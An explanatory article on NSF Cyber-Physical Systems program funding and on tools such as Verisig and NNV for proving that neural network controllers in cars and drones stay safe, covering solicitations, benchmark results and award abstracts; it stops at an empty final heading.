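# NSF Cyber-Physical Systems funding for the verification of neural network controllers

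## What is the CPS program, and why did it take up neural network controllers?

The Cyber-Physical Systems program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research on machines in which software and a physical process act on each other. These machines, such as cars, drones and insulin pumps, are called cyber-physical systems (CPS). From the late 2010s, some of the program's grants funded research on how to prove mathematically that such a machine stays safe when its controller is a neural network. Verisig and NNV are the best-known software tools for doing this.

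### A network in a loop

In a simple example, a car follows a truck that travels along a highway at a steady 20 meters per second. Ten times a second, sensors measure the gap to the truck and the car's speed, and a small neural network turns those two numbers into an acceleration command. Control engineers call the physical process being controlled, here the moving car, the plant, and they describe it with equations of motion. The gap shrinks at a rate equal to the car's speed minus the truck's, and the car's speed changes at the rate the command sets. The network is the controller, and its weights are fixed after training, so the same measurements always produce the same command.

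The plant and controller form a closed-loop system because each one's output is the other's input. The command changes the speed, which changes the gap, and the network receives the new gap a tenth of a second later. *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program* (Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter, 2025), a set of NSF slides, calls this "tight bidirectional interdependence" and advises applicants to explain to reviewers where their project has it.

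Suppose the car's builders want to know that it never hits the truck, provided the network takes over at a gap between 40 and 60 meters and a speed between 25 and 30 meters per second. They could run simulations, each starting from one gap and one speed. Trying every whole meter and every tenth of a meter per second takes 1,071 runs (21 gaps times 51 speeds). If none ends in a crash, the builders have checked 1,071 starting states, but infinitely many others lie between them. Engineers can usually argue that nothing strange happens between neighboring test points if they wrote the controller by hand, for example to brake in proportion to the closing speed. That argument is much harder to make for a neural network, because training fits its many weights to data, and its output can change sharply between two points that both look fine. A finer grid doesn't solve this, and grids become impractical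 as the number of measured quantities grows. Six quantities instead of two, with 50 values for each, would take more than 15 billion runs.

The alternative is to follow all the starting states at once. The reachable set is the set of all states the system can enter from the given starting states within a given time. If it contains no state with a gap of zero, then no run can crash within that time, including runs nobody has simulated. Computing this set exactly is usually too hard, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others.

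One can do the first step for the car by hand. Suppose an analysis of the network shows that, everywhere in the starting range, it commands braking of between 1 and 3 meters per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the speed must be between 24.7 and 29.9 meters per second, and the gap between 39.0 and 59.5 meters. The next step starts from those two ranges, and the process repeats until it covers the full time the proof requires. However, the ranges include impossible states. They allow a gap of 39.0 meters together with a speed of 24.7, but only a car that started at about 30 meters per second can have closed to 39.0, and that car is still doing about 29.7 or more. The impossible states carry over into the next step, and the excess can grow with every step. An over-approximation can include impossible states but leaves out no possible ones, so if it contains no crash, the modeled car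 is safe. If it does contain a crash, that crash may be real or a false alarm.

Why not skip the car and verify the network by itself? Because a proof about the network alone settles less than it seems to. Imagine a proof that the network brakes at exactly 3 meters per second squared whenever the gap is under 15 meters and the car is closing in. It sounds like a safety guarantee. But a car that arrives at 15 meters while closing at 10 meters per second needs 10²/(2 × 3), or about 16.7 meters, to come down to the truck's speed, and it hits the truck with the network doing precisely what the proof promised. Whether the car ever gets into that state depends on the seconds before, which is to say on the loop. The plant matters as well: hitch on a heavy trailer, so that the same command yields half the deceleration, and the same network needs about 33 meters. (The reverse also happens. One bad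 command, lasting a tenth of a second, shifts the speed by a few tenths of a meter per second, and the next commands may well correct it. A flawed network can sit in a safe loop.)

### The program and its money

NSF set up the CPS program in 2008, well before its calls for proposals addressed neural network controllers. NSF refers to these calls as solicitations, and they set the scope and budget for proposals. The agency's computing and engineering directorates issued the first one, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (NSF 08-611), with proposals due on February 27, 2009. Most later solicitations have the same title, so they are easiest to tell apart by number.

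Dubey and colleagues put the program's total at about $856 million across 1,424 awards from 2009 to 2025, or roughly $600,000 per award. This total covers all CPS research, including traffic control, medical devices, farm machinery, networking and security, so it overstates NSF's investment in safe learning-based control. The slides give no separate figure for verification in general or for the verification of neural networks. Universities that work together on one project can submit separate proposals and receive separate awards, so there were probably fewer than 1,424 projects, and the average per project was probably higher than $600,000.

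Some of the money for these awards came from other agencies. The program's partners included the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Highway Administration, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Agriculture. When Homeland Security or the Department of Transportation selected a proposal, that agency transferred funds to NSF, which then made the award.

### What NSF asked for

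In the 2017 edition of *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, NSF revised its language on design and verification to emphasize "rapid, real-time verification" for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. NSF explicitly added learning to its discussion of verification a year later.

NSF's 2018 solicitation, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (NSF 18-538), listed verification as one of thirteen core research areas, which also included control, safety, privacy and networking. NSF wrote that some cyber-physical systems may require "dependable, high-confidence, or provable behaviors". It also wrote that artificial intelligence and machine learning were challenging traditional ideas in the field. It asked what "high confidence and verification" mean for autonomous systems "that learn from their experiences", and how to reconcile machine learning with "model-based design and formal methods".

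Neural network controllers conflict with the way engineers are used to designing and verifying control systems. In model-based design, engineers write equations for the physical system and derive a controller from them, so they can explain why each part of the controller is there. Formal methods prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Both work best when somebody can specify what the controller is supposed to compute. Nobody has done this for a trained network, which comes from a data set and a training procedure and consists of a large table of weights.

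This passage is the most direct explanation on record of why the program took up neural network controllers. CPS researchers already had methods for proving things about control loops, and NSF asked them what happens to those methods when one part of the loop is produced by training. The two questions only invited proposals on the subject. NSF divided the expected budget by project size, not by topic, so a proposal on neural network controllers competed with proposals on everything else in the program.

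NSF's questions also cover more than the problem that tools such as Verisig and NNV address. A system that learns from its experiences may keep learning while it operates, but the weights of the network in the car example were fixed after training. Proving something about a fixed network in a loop is a reasonable first answer to NSF, though it leaves open the harder problem of verifying a system that is still learning.

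The CPS program had three classes of project in 2018. Teams could request up to $500,000 for a Small project and up to $1 million for a Medium project, both over at most three years. For Frontier projects, which addressed problems that a set of smaller projects could not solve, they could request up to $7 million over four to five years. NSF expected to fund about ten Small, twenty Medium and two Frontier projects with $29.5 million. Medium and Frontier projects had to validate their theory with a demonstration in a prototype or testbed, so a team that wanted more than $500,000 could not deliver proofs alone.

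NSF described its 2019 revisions as minimal. *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (2019), numbered NSF 19-553, repeats both questions word for word. It changes the funding and adds a pointer to Formal Methods in the Field, a neighboring NSF program, for work on systems "with provable guarantees".

The 2020 edition of NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (NSF 20-563) added machine learning, "including real-time learning for control", to the list of core areas and dropped information management. NSF kept the two questions about verification and added a sentence before them encouraging methods that combine data-driven and model-based learning for real-time control. Until then, NSF had presented learning mainly as a challenge to established methods. Now it also encouraged more work on learning, particularly in real time. A proof about a network with fixed weights does not cover a controller that learns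 in real time.

| Solicitation | Expected funding | Expected awards | Small, up to | Medium, up to | Frontier, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 18-538 (2018) | $29.5 million | 20 to 32 | $500,000 | $1 million | $7 million |
| NSF 19-553 (2019) | $51.5 million | 35 to 45 | $500,000 | $1.2 million | $7 million |
| NSF 20-563 (2020) | $17 million | 10 to 15 | not invited | $1.2 million | $7 million |

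The swings in the table are weak evidence of changes in NSF's interest in verification. All the amounts are expectations that depended on available funds, and in 2020 NSF did not invite Small proposals and planned to accept Small and Medium proposals without a deadline from the following fiscal year. NSF issued *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* again in 2021, as NSF 21-551, and in 2024, as NSF 24-581. The 2024 solicitation was the last to cover only the CPS program.

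### The 2025 merger and the state of the call in 2026

In July 2025 NSF folded the program into a much larger call, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), numbered NSF 25-543. The call covers eleven programs of the computing directorate and offers up to $280 million a year for up to 600 awards. It replaced the 2024 solicitations for CPS and for Smart and Connected Communities, a program for technology projects that researchers carry out with towns and other communities. NSF merged the two programs into one, Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities. Because the $280 million is a total for all eleven programs, readers can no longer tell from the call how much NSF expects to spend on CPS.

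NSF has dropped the old project classes. A project may now request at most $1 million over at most four years, and NSF discourages spending more than $300,000 in any year. These limits change little for a typical verification project, with one or two professors and a few students, but they rule out a project on the scale of the old Frontier class. Applicants also no longer have to build a demonstration. Dubey and colleagues told them that NSF would enforce no requirements from the earlier CPS solicitations, but still advised them to "move beyond simplified examples".

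Applicants choose between a foundational track and a community-inspired one. NSF's program page, *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)*, lists among the foundational track's interests "safe learning" and formal methods for verifying cyber-physical systems, "including those that integrate AI". NSF posed this as an open question in 2018 and now lists it as one topic among several. The topic is still broad enough to include both a camera that recognizes pedestrians and a network that sets the acceleration.

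Two announcements in 2026 could have changed this arrangement. On August 17, NSF released twelve funding notices worth over $1.5 billion in total. According to NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026), the only one from the computing directorate is Expeditions in Computing, which funds very large projects. NSF's *New funding opportunity* gives a limit of $15 million per project and an estimate of two to four awards per competition. The list includes neither CPS nor Future CoRe, but three engineering divisions that co-sponsored earlier CPS solicitations have their own notices on it.

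On September 10, Stone (2026), NSF's acting head, wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that the agency's funding opportunities "are being consolidated, simplified". The plan will separate calls for discovery-focused research from calls for translation into practice, for infrastructure and for training. The passage does not name CPS. If NSF applies the plan strictly, the foundational track should fit easily, but the community-inspired track should fit less easily because it mixes basic research with practical work for a particular community. Another difficulty for the second track is the state of NSF's social science directorate, one of the program's partners. COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026), from an association that lobbies for social science, reports that the directorate received none of the August notices and that the president's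 budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes to dismantle it.

The 2025 call, NSF 25-543, appears to remain in force for verification research. None of the August notices replaces it, and the archived copy of the 2019 solicitation on NSF's website lists NSF 25-543 as the latest version. Researchers may submit at any time, and the next target date in the call is February 4, 2027.

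## How do Verisig and NNV prove that a controller is safe?

Both tools over-approximate the reachable set, as the hand calculation for the car did. That calculation assumed limits on the network's braking command, and finding such limits is the hard part. Verisig does it by turning the network into differential equations, so that software for analyzing plants can handle the network too. NNV passes geometric sets through the network one layer at a time.

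### Verisig: the network as a differential equation

A neuron adds its weighted inputs and an offset to get a number z, then applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, to z. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) covers networks that use the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. (The tanh function, a stretched version of the same curve, works in almost the same way.) The method relies on the fact that the sigmoid solves a simple differential equation.

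Let g(t) = σ(tz), where t is an artificial time that runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the plant's time. At t = 0, g equals 0.5 for every z. It then changes at the rate g′ = z·g·(1 − g), and at t = 1 it equals σ(z), the neuron's output.

Suppose that z can lie anywhere between 1 and 2. All the solutions start at 0.5 and increase, at first at rates between 0.25 and 0.5. They range from 0.62 to 0.73 at t = 0.5, and from 0.73 to 0.88 at t = 1. For a single neuron, it would be simpler to compute σ(1) and σ(2) directly. This method is useful because the plant is also described by differential equations, so one tool can analyze the network and the plant together.

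To do this for a whole network, Verisig builds a hybrid system, a model that follows differential equations within a mode and can jump between modes. A network of L layers with N neurons each becomes a system with L + 1 modes, one for each layer and one that loads the measurements. The system has 2N states, N for the neurons' g values and N for their z values, plus two for bookkeeping. The z values stay constant within a mode. When the artificial time reaches 1, the system jumps to the next mode. The jump multiplies the g values by the next layer's weights and adds the offsets to get the new z values, and it resets every g to 0.5 and the artificial time to zero. Real time does not advance until the last mode delivers the command. The plant then moves under that command until the next measurement, when the cycle repeats.

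The translation is exact. Verisig then passes the combined system to Flow*, an existing reachability tool, which introduces the only over-approximation by enclosing the solutions in polynomials with error margins.

Ivanov and colleagues also proved that some algorithm can always decide whether a network's outputs stay within given limits if the network has one hidden layer, its inputs are bounded by intervals, and its weights meet mild conditions. They proved the same for deeper networks, assuming Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials.

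Their first experiment was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards by trial and error. An underpowered car sits in a valley and has to back up one slope to gather speed for the other. It earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses 0.1·u² at every step, where u is the acceleration command. By convention, a controller has solved the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 random starts. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons would score at least 90 from *every* starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

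The researchers cut the range of starting positions into 13 pieces, because the network acts very differently from different positions, and that spread causes large errors. Verisig proved the claim for 12 of the pieces in about three hours in total. It failed on the piece from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulation from −0.6 scored 88 points, so this was a real violation. A score of 88 means that the car reached the top but used too much effort on the way. The usual test could easily miss such a flaw, because the failed piece makes up only a twentieth of the range and its bad scores would barely change the average.

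In the second experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons controls a quadrotor with six state variables by picking one of eight commands at each step. Verisig proved that, from any start in a square 10 centimeters wide, the quadrotor stays within 0.32 meters of its planned path along each axis for 30 steps, which is close enough to clear the obstacles. The proof was split into 16 pieces and took about seven and a half hours. This problem was harder than Mountain Car because the network chooses among separate commands. Wherever the reachable set straddles the border between two commands, Verisig has to follow both, so the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

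Ivanov and colleagues then compared Verisig with mixed-integer programming on neural networks alone, without a plant. Mixed-integer programming is an optimization method in which some variables can take only whole values. It replaces each sigmoid with about 100 straight pieces and gives each piece a yes-or-no variable. The test networks had two to ten layers of 16 to 128 neurons. Mixed-integer programming was faster for small networks and for large ones with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers. Verisig's running time grew only linearly, because it repeats the same computation for each layer. This helps with deep networks, but the controllers in both experiments had just two hidden layers. A better argument for Verisig is that mixed-integer programming cannot represent most nonlinear plants.

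### NNV: sets that keep track of what belongs together

Verisig needs smooth activation functions. Many networks use the ReLU instead, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a Matlab toolbox that can analyze ReLU networks exactly, and sigmoid and tanh networks approximately. Most of its methods for control loops rely on star sets.

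A star set consists of all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where c is the center, v₁ to vₘ are direction vectors, and the weights α₁ to αₘ satisfy linear constraints. The car behind the truck starts with a gap of 40 to 60 meters and a speed of 25 to 30 meters per second. These starting states form a star set with center (50, 27.5), directions (10, 0) and (0, 2.5), and both weights between −1 and 1.

If the car coasts for a tenth of a second, the gap shrinks by 0.1 × (speed − 20), so the center moves to (49.25, 27.5) and the second direction becomes (−0.25, 2.5). The constraints do not change. The new entry of −0.25 makes the gap depend on the speed, so a gap of 39.0 meters now occurs only with a speed of 30. The hand calculation stored the two ranges separately and lost this link, so it included impossible states.

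Applying a layer's weights and offsets to a star takes equally little computation, so the remaining step is the ReLU. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, gives an exact method for this step. If a neuron's input x ranges from −1 to 2, the method splits the star in two. One part gets the extra constraint x ≥ 0, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged, with outputs from 0 to 2. The other gets x < 0, and the ReLU sets its output to 0. Together the two stars describe the output exactly, but every neuron whose input range straddles zero can double the number of stars. A network of 100 neurons could produce 2¹⁰⁰ stars, or about 10³⁰, although the actual number is usually far smaller.

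The approximate method keeps a single star. It adds one weight for the neuron's output y and requires only that y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. On a graph of y against x, these constraints form a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The true ReLU follows two of its sides, so the rest of the triangle contains outputs the neuron cannot produce. At x = 0, for example, the neuron outputs 0, but the star includes values up to 2/3. If such a star touches the unsafe states, the result is "unknown" unless a simulation finds a real violation.

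In the 2020 paper, Tran and colleagues measured the trade-off on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, without a plant. For one safety property, the exact method gave a definite answer for all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds. The approximate method took 52 seconds and proved 29 networks safe, but could not decide the other 16. A method based on zonotopes, a more restricted kind of set, took 3 seconds but proved two networks safe.

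In a closed loop, stars also let NNV match each of the network's commands to the states that produced it, because both depend on the same weights α. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses this property for linear plants. An older method, based on polyhedra, lost the connection between commands and states, and its errors grew so quickly that it could not prove an emergency braking system safe. The star method found the entire range of starting conditions for which the same system was safe.

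The exact method requires more computation here too, because the number of stars grows from one control step to the next. NNV's faster method replaces the stars after every step with one box that contains them all, but the box also includes some states the system cannot reach. If the plant is nonlinear, NNV has no exact method and relies on CORA, a separate reachability tool, to over-approximate the plant's motion.

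### The cruise-control study

Tran and colleagues tried NNV on an adaptive cruise control with six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of a lead car and of the car behind it. A ReLU network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the rear car's acceleration ten times a second. The safe distance between the cars is 10 meters plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the rear car's current speed. The rear car starts at 30 to 30.5 meters per second, so the safe distance is at most 52.7 meters, and the actual distance is 59 to 62 meters. Then the lead driver brakes hard, with a command of −5 meters per second squared. The rear car must keep at least the safe distance for the next 5 seconds, or 50 control steps.

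With a linear plant, the answer depended on how fast the lead car was going when it braked. NNV proved the system safe for speeds of 27 to 30 meters per second, at about ten seconds of computing for each band of 1 meter per second. It found the system unsafe in the three bands from 24 to 27. These were not false alarms, because with this method NNV reports "unsafe" only if one of 1,000 random simulations breaks the rule. (Breaking the rule means getting too close, which need not end in a collision.)

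Tran and colleagues then added a small friction term, 0.0001 times the square of the speed, which makes the plant nonlinear. All six bands were then unsafe, including the three that had passed with the linear model. At 30 meters per second, the term lowers a car's acceleration by about 0.045 meters per second squared, less than a hundredth of the lead car's braking, and it slows both cars. They called the result surprising and attributed it to the network having been trained on the linear model. Either the linear case had barely passed, or the network reacts sharply to very small changes in its inputs.

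The proof for the linear plant remains correct, but it does not cover a car that obeys slightly different equations. A proof from either Verisig or NNV covers one plant model, one set of weights, one range of starting states and one period of time. This problem doesn't arise with Mountain Car, which exists only as equations, so the model and the plant are the same. With a real quadrotor, somebody still has to show that the model is close enough to the aircraft.

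Engineers can include some of that uncertainty in the model, for example as an unknown error of limited size in the acceleration. The proof then covers every error within the limit. But a larger limit makes the reachable set larger, which makes a false alarm more likely.

### How far the methods reach in 2026

The best recent evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools in the category for neural network controllers, including NNV. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. NNV did not take part in 2026, and Verisig's developers last co-wrote one of the category's reports in 2021. The 12 benchmarks and the hardware stayed the same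 between the two years, and the results were essentially unchanged apart from some large speedups in JuliaReach.

The additions in NNV 3.0 include checks on video classifiers, malware detectors and the fairness of predictions, according to the *NNV 3.0 Summary* by VeriVITAL, the group that develops the tool. Most of the new work therefore does not concern controllers. One addition, ModelStar, covers networks whose weights deviate within known limits, for instance through rounding or hardware faults, which slightly loosens the assumption that weights are fixed.

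The competition's control problems are still small. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the plants have between 2 and 12 state variables. In 2020, NNV could already analyze image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters, but those networks do not control a plant. In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran and Xiang (2020) attribute the difficulty of verifying closed loops to the interaction between a nonlinear network and the physical dynamics.

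| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Three tools found a violation, each within 7 seconds |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 seconds, CORA in 412; JuliaReach could not |
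| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | CORA proved it for a smaller set of starts only |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool proved it for the full set of starts |

The cruise-control benchmark includes the same friction term as the 2020 study, so friction does not rule out a proof. But the scenario is much gentler, because the lead car brakes with a command of −2 instead of −5 and starts at least 79 meters ahead. The quadrotor shows clearer progress since 2019. Its model has twice as many state variables as Verisig's did, and its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA needs half a minute, while Verisig took hours, though the two tasks and computers differ.

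On ten of the twelve benchmarks, at least one tool either proved the requirement or found a violation. For one of the ten, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the tools modeled a pilot who follows a fixed rule, which is easier than allowing every response the benchmark permits. The exceptions are cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and spacecraft docking. CORA's cart-pole proof covers less than 3 percent of the original starting set, because it uses only 40 percent of each of the four starting ranges. In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear requirement for the tools' failure on docking, since the plant and the controller are fairly simple.

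A third benchmark, a single pendulum, shows that the model must also include the controller's timing. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the requirement for a network that updates its command 20 times a second. In immrax, which models the network as responding continuously, the same network violated the requirement, and a simulation confirmed this.

The main obstacle to verifying larger systems is error that accumulates over control steps, as it did in the hand calculation. Both the network and the plant can magnify it. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this is why most tools fail on cart-pole. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second proof has to cover 500 control steps. On the docking benchmark, CORA's reachable set grows extremely large over time even though the simulated runs look stable.

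The usual remedy is to split the starting set into pieces and analyze each one separately, as Ivanov and colleagues did by hand in 2019. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor. The computation required rises steeply with the number of uncertain state variables, because halving the range of each of 12 variables already gives 4,096 pieces.

Developers can also train a controller to be easier to verify. The navigation benchmark includes two networks of the same size, one with standard training on single points and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained network in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times faster than the standard one. JuliaReach verified it in 7.6 seconds but could not verify the standard network.

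## What did the award abstracts promise, and what did they mean by "learning-enabled"?

NSF posts a public summary of each grant's planned work, called an award abstract. In these abstracts, many CPS researchers propose safety guarantees for "learning-enabled" systems, a broad term that DARPA, the US military's research agency, also used. A system is learning-enabled if any part of it learned its behavior from data. That part may be a controller with fixed weights (as in the car example), a network that interprets camera images, or software that keeps learning while the system operates. A proof about a fixed controller does not cover perception or continued learning.

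The six projects below cover this range. Four of them are CAREER awards, which NSF gives to junior faculty.

| Project and award number | Investigator | University | Dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision procedures for AI-controlled systems (1845194, then 2002405) | Yasser Shoukry | Maryland, then UC Irvine | May 2019 to April 2024 | not listed |
| Deep contracts (1846524, then 2514748) | Pierluigi Nuzzo | Southern California, then UC Berkeley | July 2019 to October 2026 | not listed |
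| Safe learning-enabled systems (2038493) | Mario Sznaier, with Octavia Camps | Northeastern | October 2020 to September 2024 | about $880,000 |
| Input quantization (2237229) | Stanley Bak | Stony Brook | August 2023 to July 2028 | $549,253 |
| Assumption engineering (2440920) | Ivan Ruchkin | Florida | June 2025 to May 2030 | about $600,000 |
| Reachability for nonlinear systems (2534982) | Sriram Sankaranarayanan | Colorado Boulder | June 2026 to May 2029 | $600,000 |

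CPS-VO, a website for CPS researchers, lists no amounts for the two projects that began in 2019. NSF gave both projects new award numbers when their investigators changed universities. Nuzzo's project moved to Berkeley with his DesCyPhy Lab, and its abstract on CPS-VO repeats the 2019 text word for word, although the new award number looks like that of a project that began in 2025. Anyone who counts award numbers will therefore count this project twice, and its abstract is not evidence of how researchers wrote in 2025.

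### The argument for guarantees

The investigators make much the same case for their projects, that learned components are fragile and increasingly common in machines that can hurt people, so engineers need guarantees. Nuzzo's abstract on CPS-VO cites accidents involving semi-autonomous vehicles and the sensitivity of learning-enabled systems to their training data. In the University of Maryland's *Shoukry Wins NSF CAREER Award* (2019), Shoukry linked failures of AI-controlled systems to "human fatalities". Tran and Xiang point to networks that react wrongly to slight changes in their inputs. In an abstract on CPS-VO, Sean Gao of UC San Diego, whose project began in 2021, calls the lack of formal assurance "the key bottleneck" to wider use of autonomous systems.

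Bak writes in the abstract on Stony Brook University's project page that superior performance 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable when safety is at stake. The car in the earlier example receives 36,000 commands an hour, so a 0.1% failure rate would mean 36 bad commands an hour.

This is a good argument for guarantees, but it doesn't show that a proof about a controller would have prevented any of the accidents. If a camera fails to detect a pedestrian, proving that the controller brakes for every detected pedestrian doesn't help. Sensitivity to small changes also matters less in a feedback loop, where later commands may correct an error. The cruise-control study, with its tiny friction term, is better evidence.

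### Fixed controllers

Bak proposes to replace a learned component with an approximation that is easier to verify. The main method, input quantization, rounds inputs to a limited set of values before they reach the network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already applied it to networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

Suppose the car's software rounds the gap to the nearest half meter, up to 100 meters, and the speed to the nearest tenth of a meter per second, up to 40. That leaves 201 × 401 = 80,601 possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them and store the commands in a table. Unlike the grid of simulations in the car example, which left untested points between its starting states, the table covers every case the network can face, because a gap of 40.1 meters produces the same command as a gap of 40. The plant still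 moves continuously, so the proof still requires reachability analysis, but it doesn't require analyzing the inside of the network. The method therefore also works for learned components that are not neural networks.

The proof covers the rounded controller, so the car has to use the rounding too. Finer rounding stays closer to the original network's performance but makes the table larger. The number of inputs affects the table's size even more. Six inputs with 200 values each give 64 trillion combinations, and a camera image has far more than six inputs. Bak's abstract offers "justified trust in AI systems", which is much broader than this method can deliver. A project poster (Bak, 2024) narrows the goal to practical verification for neural network control systems "with small numbers of inputs". It also shows two closed-loop runs in which compressed collision-avoidance networks were unsafe.

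Another advantage of running the network itself is that a table built on the car's own computer already contains the small rounding errors in the network's arithmetic. Many verification tools are vulnerable to such errors. Teuber (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, warns that these errors can accumulate and lead to unsafe decisions, and that research on low-precision networks usually leaves out the closed loop.

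Sankaranarayanan's project is the closest to the tools described earlier. It proposes new tools for nonlinear systems, because existing methods scale badly, especially when the system includes AI components. The abstract, which AI Analytics reproduces from NSF's award record, describes reachability analysis as predicting "all possible future behaviors" of a system. A proof can do this only for a model of the system, which is probably the intended meaning, since the abstract lists uncertain models among the difficulties.

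In the 2019 abstract on CPS-VO, Shoukry promised more than either of them. The project would develop tools that analyze an AI controller and its plant together, as Verisig and NNV do. It would also identify the environments in which a system is guaranteed to work, predict failures in real time, and work out how to assign blame for them.

A proof finished before the machine starts can't predict failures in real time, because they may come from something the model leaves out. Software would have to keep comparing measurements with what the model allows while the machine runs. If a verified car crashes, at least one of the proof's assumptions was false, but the proof doesn't show whether the error was in the equations of motion, the starting range or something else.

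On a later poster, Shoukry acknowledged that a formally verified system may still fail because the real system differs from the model, and that there are no widely accepted mathematical specifications of correct behavior for AI agents. Part of the project therefore takes a specification and a plant model as given, and trains a controller so that the closed loop provably meets the specification.

Shoukry (2024) reports verifying networks with millions of parameters in a few seconds. Verifying neural networks is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for every network, so Shoukry looked for network structures that are easy to verify. The result applies to networks by themselves, not to closed loops.

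### Learned perception

Cameras make verification harder because nobody has equations for the images they produce. If a radar measures the distance to a truck ahead, a proof can start from a range of distances. But no formula describes every image a camera could produce of a truck 40 meters ahead in rain, fog or low sun.

Nuzzo's project covers learned perception as well as learned decisions and connects them through contracts. A contract pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G. On a poster, Nuzzo (2024) defines a component as satisfying its contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G, where M is the set of the component's possible behaviors. This means the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does.

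Suppose the contract for the car's camera assumes daylight and guarantees that the estimated gap is accurate to within 1 meter. The controller's contract assumes an error of at most 1 meter and guarantees that the car never hits the truck. Together, the two contracts guarantee no collision in daylight, without anyone having to analyze the camera images and the car's dynamics in a single calculation.

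However, someone still has to show that the camera meets its contract. Nuzzo's "deep contracts" use probabilities, so a camera could guarantee an error below 1 meter with a stated probability. The safety guarantee for the whole car then becomes probabilistic too. This fits real cameras better than an absolute guarantee, but is weaker than the proofs from Verisig and NNV.

Some of Nuzzo's work deals with fixed controllers. The poster includes a method that converts a network that chooses from a list of commands into an equivalent decision tree, which made verifying Mountain Car up to 20 times faster. The tree's size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method, like Bak's, is unsuitable for camera images.

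Stephen Tu of the University of Southern California takes a statistical approach to perception in a 2025 abstract on CPS-VO. A learned component compresses data from cameras and laser scanners into a summary, with a margin of error that holds with high probability. Formal methods then produce a controller that is safe within that margin.

Such a guarantee gets weaker as the machine keeps running. If the margin has at most a 0.1 percent chance of failing at each control step, the chance of at least one failure in 50 steps can be as high as 5 percent. Over an hour, or 36,000 steps, the chances add up to more than 100 percent, so the sum no longer guarantees anything. The 0.1 percent may also be wrong, because a controller's own actions can take the machine into situations unlike those in the training data. In the abstract, Tu calls this problem distribution shift and proposes to address it.

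### Systems that keep learning

Sznaier and Camps received a grant of $880,000, according to Northeastern University's *Creating Safe Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their abstract on CPS-VO describes "verifiable safe" systems that receive data and make decisions during operation, and adapt to previously unseen scenarios. A proof about a fixed network cannot cover that adaptation. The work has three parts: learning simple structures in the data, drawing conclusions from them in real time, and making verifiable decisions. The structures are meant to turn verification into a problem about hybrid systems, the type of model that Verisig also uses.

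If a network's weights change during a drive, engineers could try to verify every network the learning procedure might produce, but that is a much larger problem. They could also look for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the weights. Sznaier and Camps draw on viability theory, the study of the states from which a system can still stay within its limits, which suggests how such a guarantee could work.

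In the car example, suppose the brakes can always deliver 3 meters per second squared, so a car closing at 10 meters per second needs about 16.7 meters to brake, as before. A simple supervisor could keep the car safe, whatever the network learned, by letting the learning controller do anything while the gap is comfortably larger than the braking distance and applying full braking otherwise.

This guarantee still assumes that the brakes work as modeled and that the truck keeps a steady speed. On ice, the 16.7 meters would be too short. Sznaier and Camps don't say in the abstract what kinds of unseen scenarios they mean, but any proof would have to limit them.

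Learning during operation also creates a security problem, because an attacker who can influence what a controller learns can change the controller. Fanxin Kong notes in a CAREER abstract on CPS-VO that systems built with safe reinforcement learning remain vulnerable to attacks during both operation and training.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

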